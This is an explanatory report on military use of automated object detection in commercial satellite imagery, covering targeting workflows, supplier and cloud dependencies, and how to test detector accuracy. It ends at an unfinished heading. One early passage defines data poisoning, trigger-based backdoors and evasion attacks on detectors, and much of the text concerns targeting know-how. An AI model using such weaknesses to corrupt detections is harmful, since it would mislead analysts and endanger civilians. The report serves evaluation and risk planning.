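# Automated object detection in commercial satellite imagery: military dependence, data poisoning and unverified outputs in targeting

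## How a satellite image becomes a detection, and a detection a possible target

Automated object detection uses trained software to find things such as aircraft, ships and vehicles in satellite images. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it because satellites now take far more pictures than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, an American company that sells satellite imagery, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's pictures, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

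Governments fly their own reconnaissance satellites but also buy many images from companies. Commercial images add capacity that government satellites lack, and because they are unclassified, armed forces can share them with allies. In the United States, much of this work falls to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the armed forces and the intelligence services. *NRO, NGA & Space Force ISR Turf War Explained* (Collins, 2026) describes a current dispute over which agency should buy the images, involving NGA, the Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the government's spy satellites.

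An object detector is a trained model that marks objects in an image with boxes. Each marked object is a detection, which does not establish that a ship or launcher is really there. A detection remains an unverified output until someone checks it against evidence that does not come from the model.

### One image, from orbit to target file

Suppose NGA wants to know how many aircraft are at a foreign airfield. A satellite owned by Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence; SatNews, *Vantor Secures $5.3 Million NGA Contract to Deliver AI-Driven Global Terrain Monitoring*, 2026), or by a competitor such as Planet or BlackSky, takes a picture. It sends the picture by radio to a ground station that the imagery firm owns or rents, sometimes from a cloud company. The firm then corrects the distortions caused by camera angle and terrain, matches each pixel to a position on the Earth and records when the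 picture was taken. If the positions are wrong, every box that a detector later draws will be in the wrong place.

The finished image goes into a cloud store. Typically a cloud company owns the machines, while the imagery firm or the agency controls the data on them. In its capabilities guide, NGA describes an unclassified "data lake" of 1.4 million licensed images (nearly 200 terabytes) from suppliers that include BlackSky, Planet and the radar-satellite firms Capella and ICEYE. More than 200 people from government, industry and universities can use it to view images and to train and run models.

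The next step is to run the detector. Most detectors cannot process a whole satellite image at once, so software cuts it into tiles, runs the model on each tile and converts the resulting boxes to ground coordinates. Ownership varies more at this step than at any other. NGA runs its own models, but contractors do much of the work of building them. For example, NGA (2026) invited companies to an industry day that covered, among other things, a follow-on contract for developing, integrating and supporting AI models. In other cases, a company runs its own detector on its own imagery and delivers the results. In one such arrangement, four companies worked on the product before a government analyst opened it. Maxar (2025) brought in Satellogic for additional satellite images, Enabled Intelligence to help validate the model and Striveworks for the platform on which the models run.

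The analyst sees the detections in another firm's software. For US forces, this is often the Maven Smart System (MSS), made by the data company Palantir. MSS shows detections on a map alongside other intelligence. CSIS describes an interface that displays potential targets in live satellite or drone feeds inside a yellow box and lets a person confirm or correct the label. If the object looks worth attacking, staff at a military command open or update a target file, which belongs to the command and records the object's location, identity, function and the supporting evidence. By then, several handovers may separate the file from the original image, and the person reading the file may never have seen that image.

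Under the arrangement just described, Maxar delivers outputs within hours of taking an image. This delay hardly matters for a hangar, but a truck can reach the next province in that time.

### What a detector learns and what it puts out

To train a detector, people first label a large set of images by drawing boxes around the objects and giving each box a class, such as "bomber" or "cargo ship". The model, a network with millions of adjustable numbers, then produces its own boxes and classes for the same images. A formula called the loss measures how far these are from the labels, and a training program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers to reduce the loss across the whole set. Nobody specifies what a bomber looks like, so the model picks up whatever regularities in the images lower the loss, including accidental ones. If nearly every bomber in the set stands on pale concrete,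 the model may come to respond partly to the concrete.

This makes the choice of images as important as their number. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, stresses that pictures without the object often matter as much as pictures with it. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) also describes how secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they need to retrain a model when an adversary changes its equipment or camouflage. Labelling is also expensive. A news item on NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page reports a plan to buy more than $700 million of labelling services, probably over several years.

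For each object it marks, a trained detector gives a box, a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Operators mainly use the score to filter detections. They set a threshold, and the software shows only detections that score above it. A score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such detections are right, unless someone has checked that on comparable images.

Two measures describe what the analyst then gets. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects really present that the detector finds. Say that 40 aircraft stand on the airfield and that, at a threshold of 0.3, the detector draws 50 boxes, of which 36 fall on aircraft:

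- precision = 36/50 = 72%
- recall = 36/40 = 90%

Raising the threshold to 0.7 leaves 30 boxes, 28 of them correct. Precision rises to 93% and recall falls to 70%, so 12 aircraft now have no box, compared with four before. A low threshold suits a search in which a person will look at every box. A high threshold saves work, but more aircraft go undetected, so the absence of boxes is poor evidence that the ground is empty.

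Testers also need a rule for deciding whether a detection is correct. They commonly divide the area where the detector's box and the true box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. The detection counts as correct if the class matches and this ratio passes a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Two tests with different rules can give different precision for the same model on the same images.

The errors described so far are accidental, but an adversary can also try to cause them. Data poisoning means altering training images or labels so that the model trained on them makes errors. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the image contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so an ordinary accuracy test can miss the backdoor. Evasion causes errors in an already trained model by changing what appears in the image, for instance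 with paint or netting on a vehicle. Researchers measure the strength of these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted.

### NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System

Much of the public discussion of military object detection concerns "Maven", which refers to at least two different things. Both go back to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts with drone footage from the Middle East (Defense One, 2022). The drones were collecting more footage than anyone could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards.

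The work later spread to still images from satellites. A drone video shows one small area continuously, so a detector has many frames of the same vehicle to work with, but a satellite image covers a huge area in one exposure, and a vehicle in it may be only a few pixels long. NGA now lists wide-area search in overhead imagery and full-motion video as separate efforts.

In 2022 the Pentagon divided the project. NGA got the geospatial part, including the production of computer-vision models, and formally took it over in January 2023. According to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023), NGA Maven became a programme of record, an established acquisition programme, on 7 November 2023. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), a separate Pentagon office, paid for the MSS licences. The NGA Maven models find objects in images, and people use the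 MSS software to view those detections, combine them with other data and plan strikes.

Reporting often treats NGA Maven and MSS as the same system, and officials have added to the confusion. According to NGA's account of a talk by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, he credited NGA Maven with an agile graphical user interface. MeriTalk (2025) described a $28 million NGA contract with Palantir for access to MSS as an expansion of Project Maven, which it called an object detection platform. In the headline of Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, "Maven" refers to MSS.

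The difference matters when judging a detection, because a good test result for an NGA Maven model does not show that MSS displays its output faithfully, and a secure MSS can still contain inaccurate models. Not all detections in MSS come from NGA, so a reviewer who knows only that "Maven" found the launcher does not know which model found it. CSIS cites a Palantir example from March 2026 in which MSS took in detections from an outside company's AI system.

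Since 2026 the two have also had different managers, at least on paper. On 9 March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the administration and oversight of MSS to move from NGA to CDAO. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), he also took from NGA the role of authorising official, who accepts the security risk of running MSS and its commercial cloud infrastructure. CDAO has since become the Super Intelligence Office, on 13 November 2026 according to Newsroom America, so documents may use either name. NGA continued to use the models. Its director, Bredenkamp, told Congress in April that the agency's analysts use Maven-type computer vision to detect objects before they triage and study them (*Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026).

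### Buying detections, and the spread of MSS

Governments can now buy detections instead of images. NGA does so through a programme called Luno. In September 2024, it chose ten vendors for Luno A, a five-year contract for unclassified computer vision and analysis worth up to $290 million (NGA, 2024). The vendors compete for individual orders. In June 2025, Maxar, now Vantor, announced that it had won the first order, for automated detection of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at many sites at once. NGA valued the order at $3.5 million and, a few days later, announced a second object-monitoring order, worth $24.4 million, for BlackSky (NGA, 2025).

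These are small sums by defence standards, and Maxar lists the purposes as counting, classification and spotting trends and anomalies, not targeting. But NGA said in its 2024 announcement that Luno A products will "integrate directly into analytic workflows for operational use", and a count of vehicles at a base can move from a trend report into a target file without anyone having decided that the detector was fit for targeting. Whoever approves the use of such detections has to ask what the vendor's model was bought to do.

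MSS has grown much faster. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the start of the US campaign against Iran. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, from 1 October, authorised Marine Corps personnel at every level can have accounts on any network they are allowed to use. Previously, only certain Marine commands had access, and only on the military's secret-level network.

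Not all of these people work with satellite detections. Marines also file situation reports through MSS, and logistics staff use it to track supplies. The user count therefore overstates how many people act on a detector's output. But it still suggests that boxes drawn by a model are reaching many people who never trained as imagery analysts and cannot easily tell a doubtful box from a good one.

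The Marine Corps calls MSS government-owned and contractor-operated, and says the Defense Department owns its data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has called it Palantir's software-as-a-service product. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the contract terms affect who may inspect the software after something goes wrong.

### Cue, identification and target

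A detection, even one labelled "launcher", starts as a cue, which is a reason to look at a place. An identification is a judgement about what is there, such as a missile launcher of a particular type. A target here means something that a commander may attack.

Object detection entered military work as a way to direct people's attention. Stanley has explained that Project Maven began with the aim to "tip and cue", so that people did not have to stare at a screen for 16 hours a day, and NGA still describes its AI as a source of tip-offs and alerts. But a detection can come to be called a target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of MSS, a user selects what CSIS call an "AI-detected target", compares the aircraft or weapons that could strike it and gives the order, all in one program. A detector can only detect an object that resembles the ones people labelled, and calling that object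 a target assumes the answers to questions that people may not have asked yet.

Identifying an object takes more than the label a detector gives it. Pierson points out that an analyst who follows troop movements may need to know only that an object is a tank or a truck, whereas targeting can depend on whether a tank is a T-72 or a T-90, two Russian-designed models that look much alike from above. The difference can have legal and diplomatic consequences, for instance if only one side in a conflict owns the newer model. Training data detailed enough to distinguish such models are hard to get and go out of date as armies modify their equipment. An analyst may need a sharper image, a picture from another day or a radio intercept to tell which model it is.

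Identifying an object with certainty is not enough to make it a target. The law of armed conflict permits attacks only on military objectives, and it forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander therefore has to know who controls the object, how they are using it, who is nearby and whether it is still there. Detectors classify objects by shape, so they give a truck the same label and the same box whether it carries ammunition or flour.

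## Finding out what the military depends on

A military that uses automated detection for targeting depends on an imagery firm, a cloud company, a model developer and a map software maker, and it could lose any of them. Losing one seldom stops the work. Staff continue with older images, or with a new supplier's images, which nobody has tested the detector on, and the detections look the same on the map as before. Whoever approves detections for targeting therefore needs to know in advance which losses would make them less reliable.

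### Listing the dependencies

The easiest way to begin is to pick one product, such as a daily count of ships at a dozen ports, and trace it backwards until every branch ends in something the force owns and can run by itself. The branches usually lead to imagery, the detection model, updates to that model, cloud hosting and the skills of the staff. For each of these, the list should record who can cut it off, how fast the force would feel the loss and what would replace it. A first draft might look like this:

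| Dependency | Who can cut it off | How fast the loss is felt | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery | The imagery firm, its home government, an agency that passes the images on, an enemy who jams or attacks satellites | Within hours for vehicles, within weeks for buildings | A second firm already under contract, government satellites, free public images of much lower resolution |
| Detection model | The vendor, by ending the licence or switching off a hosted service | At once if the vendor runs the model, later if the force holds a copy | Another tested model, or analysts who search by eye |
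| Model updates | The vendor, or whoever controls the new training images | Slowly, as the adversary's equipment changes | Retraining by the force, if it holds the data and the rights |
| Cloud hosting | The cloud company, an enemy, an intruder | Within minutes | A second region far away, or machines on a base |
| Staff skills | Nobody in particular: people move on or stop practising | Over years, and then on the day the detector fails | Regular practice without the detector, analysts on loan from allies |

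The hosting row may be the hardest to fill in. Most states do not know in any detail which cloud companies host which of their critical services, or where the servers are, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

Fast losses are easy to notice, because a dead server leaves an empty screen. But when updates stop, the detector keeps drawing boxes with the same confidence scores while the adversary repaints its launchers, and the force may not notice for months. The replacements listed in the last column also need checking, because a second supplier without a signed contract, or a backup server without a copy of the model, can't be used on the day it is needed.

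### Ukraine's access to the American image portal

In early March 2025, after President Trump paused American intelligence and military aid to Kyiv, NGA suspended Ukraine's accounts on Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD), its main portal for commercial images bought by the US government. The portal has run since 2011 and serves more than 400,000 users, including the governments of over 55 partner countries, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery*. Maxar hosts GEGD, the National Reconnaissance Office holds contracts for the imagery, and the US government decides who may log in.

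Ukraine was not a party to any of those contracts. Maxar (2025) said in a statement on 8 March that Ukraine was not its direct customer and that any disruption came from another customer's decision about sharing intelligence. Ukrainian users could not open the portal even though Maxar had met all its commitments to its paying customers.

Accounts differ on whether Ukraine could have bought the same pictures itself. Several industry sources told Breaking Defense that the National Reconnaissance Office had not stopped them from photographing Ukraine, and the outlet reported that Kyiv could still buy directly from the companies, for the moment. Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) reports instead that the State Department barred American companies from supplying satellite data to any Ukrainian customer, public or private. Maxar's statement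 that it had changed nothing for its direct customers fits Breaking Defense's account better.

Users told the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi on 12 March that their access was coming back, a day after American and Ukrainian negotiators had met in Saudi Arabia. The interruption lasted only a few days, but an air defence battery can move in that time. Neither outlet says how many targets were missed or warnings delayed as a result. Buying imagery directly could have filled the gap only for users who already had a contract, a budget and a working way to receive the images, and a ministry cannot easily arrange any of these in a week.

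### Planet and the Iran war

A direct contract does not remove the risk, as Planet's customers found a year later. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The following week, Planet began delaying its high-resolution images of the region by 96 hours, instead of the usual few hours. On 10 March it extended the delay to 14 days and applied it to all of Iran, nearby allied bases, the Gulf states and existing conflict zones (Arana (2026), *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). On 4 April it told customers by email that it would withhold the images indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March, and release them case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest (quoted in Shakil (2026), *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*).

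Access returned gradually. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was reopening its archive. In October the reseller Apollo Mapping told clients that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had shrunk in the previous weeks (*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*). In November, Planet had still restored only partial access, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which relays a New York Times opinion piece.

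It is hard to establish who made these decisions. Planet said in March that it had consulted experts inside and outside government, and in April that it was complying with a US government request to all imagery providers. Vantor also limited who could order or buy images of the region, but said that no government had told it to and that nobody had contacted it. American law allows the government to restrict sales of high-resolution images on national security grounds, a power known as shutter control. In 2025, industry sources said that the National Reconnaissance Office had never used this power to block sales abroad. The government may not need to use it, because, as Militarnyi notes, it is these companies' largest customer, so its requests carry considerable weight.

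In a contract, a firm can promise a buyer outside the United States an exception to its own policy, but not to an order from its government. Informal government requests fall between the two, and a buyer should ask in advance how the firm would treat them.

The reports describe journalists, researchers and humanitarian organisations losing access, but none names an armed force that did. These groups' experience is still informative because they do much the same work as a military analyst who has to confirm a detection. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that the delay mainly lowered the certainty his team could reach quickly. Older images still helped the team locate a video or map the terrain, but they could not show what had happened the night before.

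Some obvious substitutes failed at the same time. The European Union gives away images from its Sentinel satellites, normally within hours. Bellingcat measured when the images appeared and found 24-hour delays in four regions, from the eastern Mediterranean to the Gulf of Oman (Williams, *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, 2026). The Mediterranean delay had begun on 28 March without announcement. After a US request, the EU published a decision on the Gulf of Oman. It withdrew the decision two weeks later, but the delay continued. A week after Bellingcat's article, the European Commission acknowledged "restrictive measures" but would not confirm where they applied, according to AFP's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026).

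A day's delay might not matter much, because Sentinel is a poor replacement anyway. Each pixel in its sharpest optical images covers an area ten metres across, so a truck fills about one pixel at most. A planner should be more worried that one government's request reached both an American company and a European public programme. Two suppliers in different countries can look independent and still stop supplying images in the same week.

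Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese companies and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places once American firms had stopped. A Western force could in principle buy such pictures too, through a reseller if necessary, but it would know little about how the supplier had processed them.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

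Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A strike near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, damaged that one too. RUSI calls this the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, the others take over. The Emirates region has three zones, and the drones knocked out two, which is more than the design allows for (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). In some places, the fire-suppression systems also caused water damage. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing company lost services, and AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions.

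No public account documents a military outage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted US military work there, and AWS declined to comment. In their RUSI commentary, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia call it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings. They also say that MSS runs on AWS, but they don't say that it runs in the Gulf. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that government work at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the Pentagon's grades for sensitive but unclassified data, stays in facilities inside the United States, but that contractors' data and non-operational data at the struck sites may have been affected. This is one contractor's view, and a force that had lost data or services would have good reason not to disclose it. His account suggests examining detection services that vendors run for military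 customers, since these may run on ordinary commercial machines, outside the rules that keep the customer's own data in its own country.

Moving to another region works only if the data are already there. Copying the nearly 200 terabytes in NGA's data lake over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 44 hours at full speed, and is possible only if the original survives. The model, its supporting software and permission to run them there must also be in place beforehand.

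Military use can make a supplier a target. International law protects civilian objects, but a commercial system can lose that protection if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and its loss would give the attacker a definite military advantage. *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026) applies this test to satellites, ground stations and the platforms that identify objects in the images. An old image sold on standard terms falls far short of the test, but a fast, tailored feed that shows one side where the other's air defences are comes much closer to meeting it. An attacker would still have to weigh the harm to civilians, which could be large for a data centre shared with banks and hospitals. A force that buys detections for targeting should therefore recognise that the enemy, too, can cut off the service, and that the purchase may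 put the supplier's other customers at risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a command wants to watch 40 sites. Provider A images 30 of them and provider B images 20, with 10 sites in common. Together they cover all 40 sites (30 + 20 − 10), but both deliver their images to the same cloud region, where the detector runs.

| What fails | Sites still covered | Sites covered by both providers |
|---|---|---|
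| Nothing | 40 | 10 |
| Provider A | 20 | 0 |
| Provider B | 30 | 0 |
| The cloud region that hosts both | 0 | 0 |

Losing A leaves 20 sites covered, but losing the cloud region leaves none, even though both companies' satellites are still taking pictures. A list of imagery suppliers would not have shown this dependence on the cloud region. The right-hand column matters for targeting because an analyst who doubts a detection in A's image can check B's image of the same site. That is possible at only 10 sites when everything is working, and at none if either provider stops.

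A rough calculation shows how much a shared weakness matters. Suppose each of two providers has a 10% chance of being unavailable in a given month, independently of the other, and the cloud region they share has a 2% chance. At a site that both providers cover, the chance of losing both is 10% × 10% = 1%. Including the cloud region raises the total to 2% + (98% × 1%), or about 3%. Two thirds of that risk comes from the shared region, and adding a third provider that delivers to the same region would still leave the total above 2%. A government request that reaches both providers adds to the risk in the same way. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of such a request, but treating the providers as independent will make the total too low.

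Losing A can also make the detector worse. Suppose its developers trained it mainly on A's images, and its recall is 90% on those but 60% on B's, which differ in sharpness and colour. If there are 50 launchers at the 20 sites that B still covers, the detector finds 30 of them, instead of the 45 it would find if it worked as well on B's images as on A's. The coverage map doesn't show this difference, because it marks all 20 sites green in both cases.

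### The model and the people

Model suppliers can also change or withhold their products. The clearest recent example is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company that makes language models. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). A court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's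 speech.

A vendor of object detectors may have similar influence. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can change the model overnight or switch it off. If the force holds a copy, the vendor can still stop sending updates, and the copy will become outdated. The force can retrain the model without the vendor only if it has the labelled images, the training software and people who know how to use them. The contract therefore has to secure these, as well as evidence from the vendor of how the model performs.

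A force can also come to depend on a vendor through habit. The industry blog New Space Economy points out that once a military process relies on one company's alerts, ordering system and AI software, switching becomes hard even when other firms sell comparable images. Staff learn one vendor's interface and one detector's quirks, including which of its mistakes to ignore.

Whether people could do without the detector depends partly on how many trained analysts are available. If an analyst needs half an hour to search one site by eye, searching 40 sites a day takes 20 hours, or two and a half eight-hour shifts. A command with three trained analysts on duty can manage that for a while, but one that has cut the team to a single person who confirms the detector's boxes cannot. That person may also be out of practice at searching an image with no boxes in it. A command can test whether its analysts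 could cope by switching the detector off for a day during an exercise and comparing what they find with what they normally report.

### What commercial supply offers, and what it costs

Armed forces accept these risks because large private fleets photograph more places more often than most governments could with their own satellites, and in normal times deliver the images within hours. Competition between firms also brings new sensors and software sooner than a state programme might. Because the images are unclassified, governments can show them to allies, parliaments and the public.

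The British seminar wargame *Space Warrior 24* (2024) tested how well these advantages hold up as a conflict worsens. It took imagery companies, the US Space Force, NATO headquarters and British defence bodies through four scenarios that ended with an attack on a NATO member. The organisers hypothesised that buying access to commercial satellites lets a force integrate them dependably and with fewer resources than owning satellites would take.

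The game supported only part of this. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which drew up the findings, saw a valuable opportunity in commercial supply but judged it unlikely to match the assurance of satellites the ministry owns. Good contracts could deal with many of the problems, but mostly at a higher price, so the buyer saves less the more certainty it asks for. A licence may also forbid sharing images, even with close allies, unless the buyer negotiates that right beforehand.

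Some of the risks participants identified were mundane. A supplier may put a hold on images that another customer has bought, making them unavailable to others. A "force majeure" clause may release a company from its obligations when an enemy blocks its satellites, just when the military needs them most. Companies also felt that admitting to such interference could hurt their business, so a customer might learn of it late. The firms were confident that they could keep working through a war, and several already operate in contested conditions. But none has done so in a conflict between major powers, and a seminar attended by suppliers cannot establish whether they would keep working through one.

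Owning satellites removes some of these risks. New Space Economy cites Sweden, whose armed forces bought radar satellites, software and ground systems from the Finnish company ICEYE and will operate the satellites and systems themselves. No foreign firm can then put a hold on Sweden's images, though the country may still need ICEYE for software updates. The British laboratory recommended combining owned satellites, cooperation with allies and bought access, since few countries can afford to own everything.

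The wargame's most important finding for targeting is that defence staff may accept less assurance in their data when sources run short or events speed up, for example by turning to a less dependable supplier. This can be sensible in a search, where a poor image is better than none, but it is dangerous in a strike, because the detector would be processing images with doubtful positions, times or processing just when the force had the fewest other images to check them against. *Space Warrior 24* proposes grading suppliers in a maturity matrix, modelled on one used by the US National Reconnaissance Office, and working out in advance how much risk is acceptable as options shrink. A command could tie its rules to those grades, for instance by letting images from a low-graded supplier prompt a closer look but never serve as the only confirmation of a target.

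## Testing how accurate the detector is in the conditions of use

A dependable supplier can still deliver images on which the detector performs badly. To find out whether this happens, testers need to run the detector on images like those it will process in service, showing objects whose positions and types they already know. Vendors' accuracy figures are seldom enough to show this, because they often come from images that resemble the training set. A model can correctly classify more than 90% of vehicles in the places where its training images were taken, but fewer than 25% in new places.

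### Stating the use and building the test set

The test starts from a written statement of what the detector is for. The statement needs to specify the object types, the sensor and its resolution, the viewing angle, the season, the terrain and the error rates the user can accept. A statement such as "finds missile launchers" is too vague to test.

The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* describes how engineers set requirements for a satellite that detects wildfires, then turned them into limits on the model's output. The service had to place a fire within 200 metres of its true position, find 95% of visible fires and raise no more false alarms than an existing NASA service. Each pixel covered 30 metres, so the outline that the model drew had to stay within 6 pixels of the real fire. The model could raise at most 52 false alarms a month. A launcher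 detector needs similar limits, and the command should set them rather than the vendor because the command bears the consequences of errors.

The test images must be new to the supplier, who could otherwise have trained on them, even by accident. They also must not be near copies of the training images. A random split of a dataset can put two pictures of the same vehicle, taken from almost the same angle, in the training set and the test set. It is safer to reserve all the images from certain places and dates for testing. In the wildfire project, someone other than the model's developer collected some of the final test images, and the model raised false alarms over the dense buildings of Tokyo. The project's internal test had found no false alarms, but software had generated the labels for that test, and some were probably wrong.

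Public datasets are a poor substitute for a purpose-built test set. Clouds cover about 55% of the Earth's land at any moment, according to *CBEN* (2026), yet the datasets it reviews contain only cloud-free optical images. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses pictures of military vehicles and notes that most are of high quality, with the vehicle in the centre. An armed force can build a better test set by parking its own vehicles at recorded positions on a training area and buying images of them, so that it knows what is there without relying on anyone's reading of the picture. The set also needs plenty of empty ground, and objects that look like launchers from above, such as fuel tankers and mobile cranes.

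Testers choose the confidence threshold on a separate batch of images and then leave it alone. If they try several thresholds on the test set and report the best, the result will flatter the detector. Finally, they report precision and recall for each condition. Suppose a test set contains 200 launchers:

| Condition | Launchers present | Launchers found | False detections | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
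| Desert, summer | 140 | 133 | 7 | 95% | 95% |
| Forest, summer | 40 | 34 | 6 | 85% | 85% |
| Open ground, snow | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% | 40% |
| All together | 200 | 175 | 25 | 88% | 88% |

The bottom row would satisfy many buyers, but in January the same detector would miss three launchers in five.

### Box overlap and mean average precision

To fill in such a table, testers match boxes to objects using the overlap ratio described earlier, called intersection over union. Suppose an aircraft's true box measures 60 by 30 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but one pixel off both horizontally and vertically. The two boxes share 59 × 29 = 1,711 pixels and together cover 1,889, so the ratio is 0.91. The same error on a truck of 6 by 3 pixels leaves 10 shared pixels out of 26, a ratio of 0.38. Under the usual minimum of 0.5, the detector's box counts as a false detection and the truck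 as a missed object, even though an analyst would have found the box good enough.

For small objects, some testers measure the distance between the predicted and true centres. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) counted a car as found if the predicted centre was within 12 pixels, or 1.5 metres, of the true one.

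Average precision (AP) combines the results at all confidence thresholds into one number. Testers rank the detections of one class by confidence score and calculate the precision at each correct detection. If there are four launchers and the ranked detections are right, right, wrong and right, the detector has missed one launcher. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct detection, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the missed launcher adds zero. AP is then (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. Some versions of AP smooth the precision values before averaging them.

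Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. The number after the name shows how much overlap is required. AP50 and mAP50 require an overlap ratio of at least 0.5, while mAP50–95 averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The choice of measure can affect whether a buyer thinks a change in conditions matters. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested landmine detectors for drones and ground robots. When conditions changed, one detector fell from 0.880 to 0.799 in mAP50, but only from 0.631 to 0.623 in mAP50–95.

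Developers find mAP useful for comparing models, but it is a weak basis for approving one. It weights every class equally, so APs of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.15 average 0.75, even if the last class is the launcher the command is looking for. The average also covers every threshold, while the command will use only one.

A model's overall accuracy can hide its failure to recognise whole classes of object. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort ships into cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. The training images came from Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite, at a resolution of about 20 metres, and the test images came from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3, at about 1.5 metres. The most accurate model classified 64.5% of the ships correctly. It recognised 99.8% of the cargo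 ships but none of the tankers or fishing boats. Cargo ships made up 64.5% of the test set, so labelling every ship "cargo" would have given the same accuracy.

A detector's average score can also hide poor performance on some types of terrain. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) generated 5,453 artificial overhead images to control the type of scene. They tested nine detectors on them, using three designs, each trained separately on three real datasets. All nine scored below their average in cities, and seven did so at industrial sites. After the team added a few thousand real images of the weak scenes to the training data, eight of the nine improved, by up to 13 points. The team counted any drop of more than one point as a weakness, so some of the gaps are small, and it measured both the weaknesses and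 the improvement on artificial images. But the method gives a buyer a cheap way to decide which real images to collect next.

### A search for 200 launchers

Launchers are rare, which lowers the detector's precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Suppose software cuts the images of a region into 1,000,000 tiles, 200 of which contain a launcher. A detector with 90% recall that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of empty tiles would correctly flag 180 tiles and wrongly flag about 1,000, giving a precision of about 15%.

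- launchers found = 200 × 90% = 180
- false detections = 999,800 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000
- precision = 180 / (180 + 1,000) ≈ 15%

About 17 in 20 detections are wrong, and the detector misses 20 launchers. It is still right on 99.9% of the tiles, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but a program that never marked anything would be right on 99.98%. The wildfire engineers stopped using plain accuracy for the same reason, since fire fills so few of the pixels in an image.

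A detector's measured precision depends largely on the share of empty tiles in the test. On a set of 200 launcher tiles and 200 empty ones, the same detector would probably make 180 correct detections and no false ones, giving a precision of 100%. In a region with 20 launchers, its precision would fall below 2%. Its recall and false-alarm rate are the same in all of these cases. A test report should therefore state both, so that the command can use its own estimate of the number of launchers to calculate the precision to expect.

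Even ordinary cars are rare in overhead images, so one occupied tile in 5,000 is less extreme than it may sound. In the Utah test set that Fang and colleagues built, 1,510 of 270,557 tiles (about 0.6%) contain a car, though the tiles are only 14 metres across.

A precision of 15% can still be useful if detections only show analysts where to look. They would check 1,180 tiles instead of a million, which would take about 20 hours at a minute per tile. For half the detections to be correct, the detector could raise a false alarm on no more than about one empty tile in 5,500. The average false alarm rate can also be misleading for a particular place, because false alarms are more common where many objects look like the target. A port full of cranes may produce far more of them than a desert.

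### How many trials are enough

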